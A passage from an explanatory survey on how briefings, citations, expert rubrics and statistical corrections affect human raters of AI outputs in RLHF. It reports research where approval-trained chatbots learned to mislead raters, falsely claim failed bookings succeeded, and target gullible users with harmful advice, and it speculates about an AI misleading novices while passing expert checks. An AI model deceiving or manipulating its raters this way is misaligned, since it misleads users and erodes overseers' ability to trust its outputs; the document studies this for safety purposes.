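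Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the original cuts to the story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They re-ran only one of the three versions of the experiment and didn't repeat the part with human raters.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many companies cut texts short during training.

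The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about well-run RLHF, but it doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained. The corrected run also suggests what informing a rater might achieve, because the reward model takes the rater's place during training. When the reward model had the full story, training produced right answers instead of arguments that only sounded right. This doesn't isolate the effect of a briefing, because the model answering the questions also received the full story.

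### When an AI's briefings affect its own training

An honest assistant's mistakes don't depend on whether raters will notice them, so a developer can measure its error rate on a sample of questions and expect a similar rate on other questions of the same kind. This no longer holds if training rewards the assistant for briefings that raters approve of, because it then removes the mistakes raters catch and keeps the ones they miss. The same can happen if one model writes both the answers and the briefings, since a briefing that makes raters overrate an answer earns the model a higher reward.

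Suppose that 80% of an assistant's briefings are right, 15% contain a clumsy error and 5% contain a convincing one. Raters approve 90% of the right briefings, 30% of the clumsy ones and 95% of the convincing ones. The convincing ones have the highest approval rate because the assistant can invent whatever evidence would be most persuasive. If each round of training multiplies each type's share by its approval rate and then rescales the shares to total 100%, the shares change as follows.

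| Rounds of training | Right | Clumsy error | Convincing error | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 81% |
| 5 | 92% | Under 0.1% | 8% | 90% |
| 50 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 92% |

The training helps at first, reducing the assistant's error rate from 20% to 8% after five rounds. By round 50, nearly half of the briefings are wrong, yet approval has kept rising. This happens because raters approve convincing errors slightly more often than accurate briefings. If they approved only 85% of the convincing errors, those errors would almost disappear. In the conspiracy experiments, invented evidence was about as persuasive as accurate evidence, which suggests that raters could approve convincing errors either more or less often than accurate briefings.

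The closest evidence for this feedback loop comes from AIs that inform the people who rate them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reused the simulated shop from their work on hindsight to test a chatbot before and after training it on customers' immediate satisfaction. When the chatbot didn't know whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it knew the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

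In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. One chatbot learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error. In simulated therapy sessions, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

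If an AI could similarly tell novice raters from experts, it could brief the experts accurately and pass their inspection while misleading the novices. The simulated users may have been easier to distinguish than real raters, because the researchers had written signs of gullibility or independence into their backgrounds. But using another AI to filter out bad conversations sometimes taught the chatbot subtler manipulation, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the problem.

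A developer can break the loop by rewarding the assistant for accuracy on questions with known answers rather than for approval. OpenAI did part of this by training CriticGPT on planted bugs. Developers can also check whether raters still catch mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of these scores by at least two points, and they told the experts to verify the scores and not copy them.

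Both methods need someone who knows the right answer. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels for testing AI assistance to become harder to collect as AI improves. They warn that developers may need new ways to establish ground truth once they can't tell an AI's ratings from an expert's.

### Four ways a briefing can mislead

A briefing can mislead through false statements, selected facts, framing or misplaced authority. The clearest evidence is about false statements. In one conversation reported by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o gave made-up evidence to a person who was unsure whether the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. The person's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

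Accurate facts can mislead nearly as well as false ones if the author selects them. When the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as its average conversation. Danry and colleagues give the example of the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. An AI can truthfully report that vaccine makers use freeze-drying and chromatography, and a reader may wrongly take these details as support for the claim. Even evidence reported in full can serve the author's purpose if the author chooses what to investigate, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does.

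The evidence on framing is mixed. Moral appeals did worse than a plain instruction to persuade, and presenting a conversation as a debate made little difference to its effect on conspiracy beliefs. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's preferences by showing them one accurate score instead of another. This suggests framing is more dangerous when it changes which question a rater answers than when it only changes the tone of the answer.

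Authority can persuade people without evidence, as the bare verdicts on headlines showed. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Authority seems to matter less when someone has already thought about the subject. People who had just explained why they believed a conspiracy theory changed their minds much less when the AI contradicted them without giving evidence.

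### Which checks stop which kind of manipulation

In response to these findings, a developer could require every briefing to quote its evidence word for word, name its sources and be challenged by an opponent. Each check works against some kinds of manipulation but not others.

| Kind of manipulation | Word-for-word quotations | Named sources | An opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Stop invented quotations, but not false claims around them | Help if raters read them | Helps if the opponent can show the error |
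| Selected facts | No protection | Help if raters read beyond the quotation | Best protection, if the opponent knows what is missing |
| Framing | No protection | No protection | Helps if the opponent may challenge the question |
| Misplaced authority | Help, since raters can judge the evidence themselves | Can help or harm | Helps, since raters no longer hear a single verdict |

Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, which makes this the easiest check. It would have caught an invented bus tour if the AI had presented it as a quotation, but not if the AI had used its own words. A developer could avoid this problem by limiting briefings to quotations, as in the most successful briefing in the Google DeepMind study.

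A rater can use named sources to find what a quotation leaves out, but only if she opens them and they are reliable. She may also trust a famous source without reading it, and so defer to it as uncritically as she would have deferred to the AI.

Adding an opponent is the only one of the three checks that gives someone a reason to supply what the first side omitted. The conspiracy experiments show how effective a correction can be. In the first, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers had also told people that the first AI had misled them. An ordinary opponent can only allege this, and a dishonest one can make the same allegation about an honest briefing.

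The opponent also has to be about as persuasive as the AI it opposes, so a human expert might not be enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

Checking a briefing's evidence won't reveal that it answers the wrong question. A developer can limit framing by fixing the question before anyone writes a briefing and having people with different standards review the briefing. Warnings about the author's motives may not do much to stop raters from deferring to a briefing that doesn't deserve it. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI intended to change their minds didn't substantially weaken its effect. The AI mostly gave people good evidence, so they may have been right to accept it. But the DeepMind raters were also warned, and they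 still followed wrong verdicts that came with reasoning.

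## Evidence from rating systems in use

Developers began showing evidence to raters before researchers had run most of these experiments. The developers' records and the public datasets that followed cover tens of thousands of ratings. But nobody assigned the evidence to raters at random, so these data can't show how the same raters would have labelled the outputs without it.

### Quoted sources beside the answer

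OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-3 model to search the web, copy out passages and write an answer that cited them (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). Contractors compared pairs of these answers, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Beside each answer, they saw the passages the model had chosen, so the model they were assessing also selected their briefing.

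Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. Contractors didn't have to check the facts for themselves, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. The researchers expected the narrower question to produce more accurate labels and more agreement, because comparing a claim with a passage is easier than establishing whether it is true.

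In the full procedure, contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were and how well they supported each claim, then chose the better answer. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and most contractors had a university degree. But for most of the project, the researchers required every step in only a tenth of comparisons and let contractors skip to the final verdict in the rest. They used only that verdict for training. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Since all of them had the references, that figure can't show how much the references helped.

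*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supported each answer with a single quotation, which software forced to match its source word for word. The researchers asked raters whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Under the instructions, an answer was not supported "if you happen to know the answer is false". This is sensible advice for an informed rater, but a rater who wrongly believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis would also be following it if she rejected a sound quotation from a study that found no link. The researchers kept only raters who agreed with them on at least 85% of test items, which would exclude some people with misconceptions, but not people whose misconceptions the researchers shared.

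Later that year, DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot that could decide when to search. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters a short extract from a web page next to any reply that relied on one. Raters chose between four replies, two with evidence and two without. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues also report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a statement, so some raters may have needed further briefing to judge the evidence.

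### What a quotation can't prove

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people to repeat misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited the company's slogan. The raters were judging whether answers were supported, not whether they were true. Their comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true, so the gap doesn't mean the quotations fooled them.

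The lower figure came from raters who saw TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotation, and judged whether GopherCite's answer was true. Both the briefing and the question raters answered changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Even so, it shows that labels can be right by their own definition and still reward false answers.

Part of the problem is that few web pages deny, for example, that an energy drink gives people wings, so a model that must quote something will find the slogan more easily than the truth. Menick and colleagues add that some true statements have no quotable source, such as that no American president was ever an AI researcher. They also warn of cherry-picked quotations, such as one from a study that others failed to replicate.

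Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method encourages this kind of selection, because it rewards a model for choosing references that contractors find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. WebGPT also sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

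Sparrow was no better than an untrained version at obeying some of its rules, including the one against medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected this was partly because it often found convincing search results to support a forbidden reply. All three teams suggested debate as a remedy. Glaese and colleagues also cautioned that people with strong beliefs can resist compelling evidence, so even a fair quotation may not correct a misconception.

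### Public votes on answers with citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from chatbots with web search over seven weeks in spring 2025. Each user asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, adding features such as an answer's length and its number of citations. Each feature's coefficient measures how strongly it is associated with winning votes.

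Answers with more citations did better, with a coefficient of 0.209. By the σ formula, an answer one unit ahead on the researchers' normalised scale would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. An AI model then checked each citation in about 800 conversations against the claim it was attached to. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, while those that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If most users had been checking sources, irrelevant citations should have helped much less and contradictory ones should have reduced an answer's share of votes.

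Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", and something other than the number of citations may have won the votes. Models that retrieved more web pages also cited more, and the extra material may have improved their answers. The "irrelevant" citations also had different faults. Some models invented a connection to the source or cited a page only loosely related to the claim, but others made claims that differed only subtly from the source, and users may have had good reason to value those citations. A vote also doesn't show whether the user opened a source or was voting for accuracy.

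A side test suggests that searching improves some answers even when users can't see the citations. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, keeping inline citations turned off. Across 544 contests, neither version had a significant lead, but users preferred the searching version for simple factual questions (p = 0.012), one of several categories the researchers examined. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers could show everyone the same answer and randomly vary whether it had supporting citations, irrelevant ones or none.

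Whatever explains such votes, a reward model trained on them could score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones. A chatbot trained against that reward model could then learn to add citations that don't support its claims.

### Scoring guides written by experts

Developers can also tell raters what to look for. Glaese and colleagues wrote short rules for the chatbot Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tested whether specific rules made raters more consistent than a general rule against harmful statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters judging the same conversations scored 0.37 with the general rule and 0.53 with the specific ones. Many of the raters who compared Sparrow's replies had never worked with the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that some unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

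OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well AI models answer questions about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the grading guides for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The guides contain 48,562 criteria, typically 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and the grader records only whether the response meets it.

A guide for the knuckle question might give 5 points for stating that the habit doesn't cause arthritis and deduct 8 for claiming that it wears away cartilage. The physician has already decided which facts are right, which ones matter and how much each is worth, so the rater only has to decide whether the answer contains them. The knuckle rater could apply both criteria correctly while still holding her false belief, so the belief wouldn't cause an error in her rating. The guide also gives its author more control than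 a paragraph of evidence would, because a rater can find a paragraph unconvincing but has to apply a criterion whether or not she believes it. If a criterion is wrong, every careful rater will make the same mistake.

To measure agreement, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians judge whether responses met 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments. Usually two physicians judged each combination of response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Three AI models labelled about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that they concerned what a good response should do, not a plain fact. The models agreed only moderately on these labels, but the result suggests that physicians who write guides are mostly setting standards.

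Differences in the physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice differed far more. Yes-or-no questions about specific content may leave less room for personal standards than five-point scales, although the two studies also differed in many other ways.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or left out needed information, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was unsettled and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling these gaps could reduce disagreement, but they haven't tested this, and the gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Questions with missing context may also come with criteria that are harder to judge. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30.0% of cases, on criteria about seeking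 needed context.

### Who does the rating now

In HealthBench, OpenAI also replaced human graders with an AI, GPT-4.1, which applied criteria written by physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. This doesn't establish that the AI is accurate, since it could share the physicians' mistakes. The length of a response can also sway AI graders, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, and the scoring for a later test, HealthBench Professional, adjusts for length.

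AI companies now pay professionals to write criteria in bulk. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist, whom it calls Katya, who took work with Mercor, a supplier of training data. She joined hundreds of people who invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Her managers didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. On a later project, she rated real users' conversations with a chatbot, and the introductory call took place 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

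Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its contractors include lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. Laboratories evidently value specialists' work, but we can't tell from their spending whether specialists label more accurately than well-briefed generalists.

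It is unclear how many of the labels that laboratories train on in 2026 come from people with AI help, and how often that help misleads them. OpenAI's 2024 announcement that it was starting to use AI critics is too old to answer either question. Contractors' accounts can't answer them either, because someone in Katya's position may not know which company will use her work. Nakano and colleagues published their contractors' instructions, average time per comparison and rates of agreement. To assess current practice, outsiders would need the same details from today's laboratories, along with who or what wrote the raters' briefings and how often the briefings were wrong.

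### Correcting ratings afterwards

A developer can also leave raters uninformed and adjust their ratings statistically. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, borrow a method from educational testing, where some markers are harsher than others. Their model predicts the odds that a rater gives an output the score k instead of the score just below it:

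log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the output's quality, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k reflects how readily that rater uses the score k. Suppose the rating is pass or fail and δ and τ are zero. An output of quality 1 has an 88% chance of passing with a lenient rater whose severity is −1, but a 50% chance with a harsh one whose severity is 1. Once the developer has estimated each rater's severity, she can compare outputs as if the same person had marked them all.

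Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries, most of them written by AI models. Some raters were consistently lenient, others were consistently harsh, and one tended to stay in the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the AI models. But a simpler analysis that ignored differences between raters had already moved one AI model from third place to second, so the adjustment didn't cause the whole change. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because the adjusted scores come from the same ratings.

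The method requires raters' work to overlap. If only one person marks the medical answers, the model can't distinguish a harsh rater from poor answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared items to link all the raters.

Even with plenty of overlap, the method does little to correct for false beliefs. The knuckle rater marks the true answer down and the myth up, so her average severity may look normal. If all the raters share her belief, the model will give the myth a high θ and treat that as a sign of quality. Severity also largely cancels out of the comparisons that developers usually collect for RLHF, since a harsh rater marks down both answers. Among the HealthBench physicians, removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Correcting the knuckle rater's label would require modeling what she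 believes about joints, as Lang and Forré propose, and someone who knows that her belief is false.
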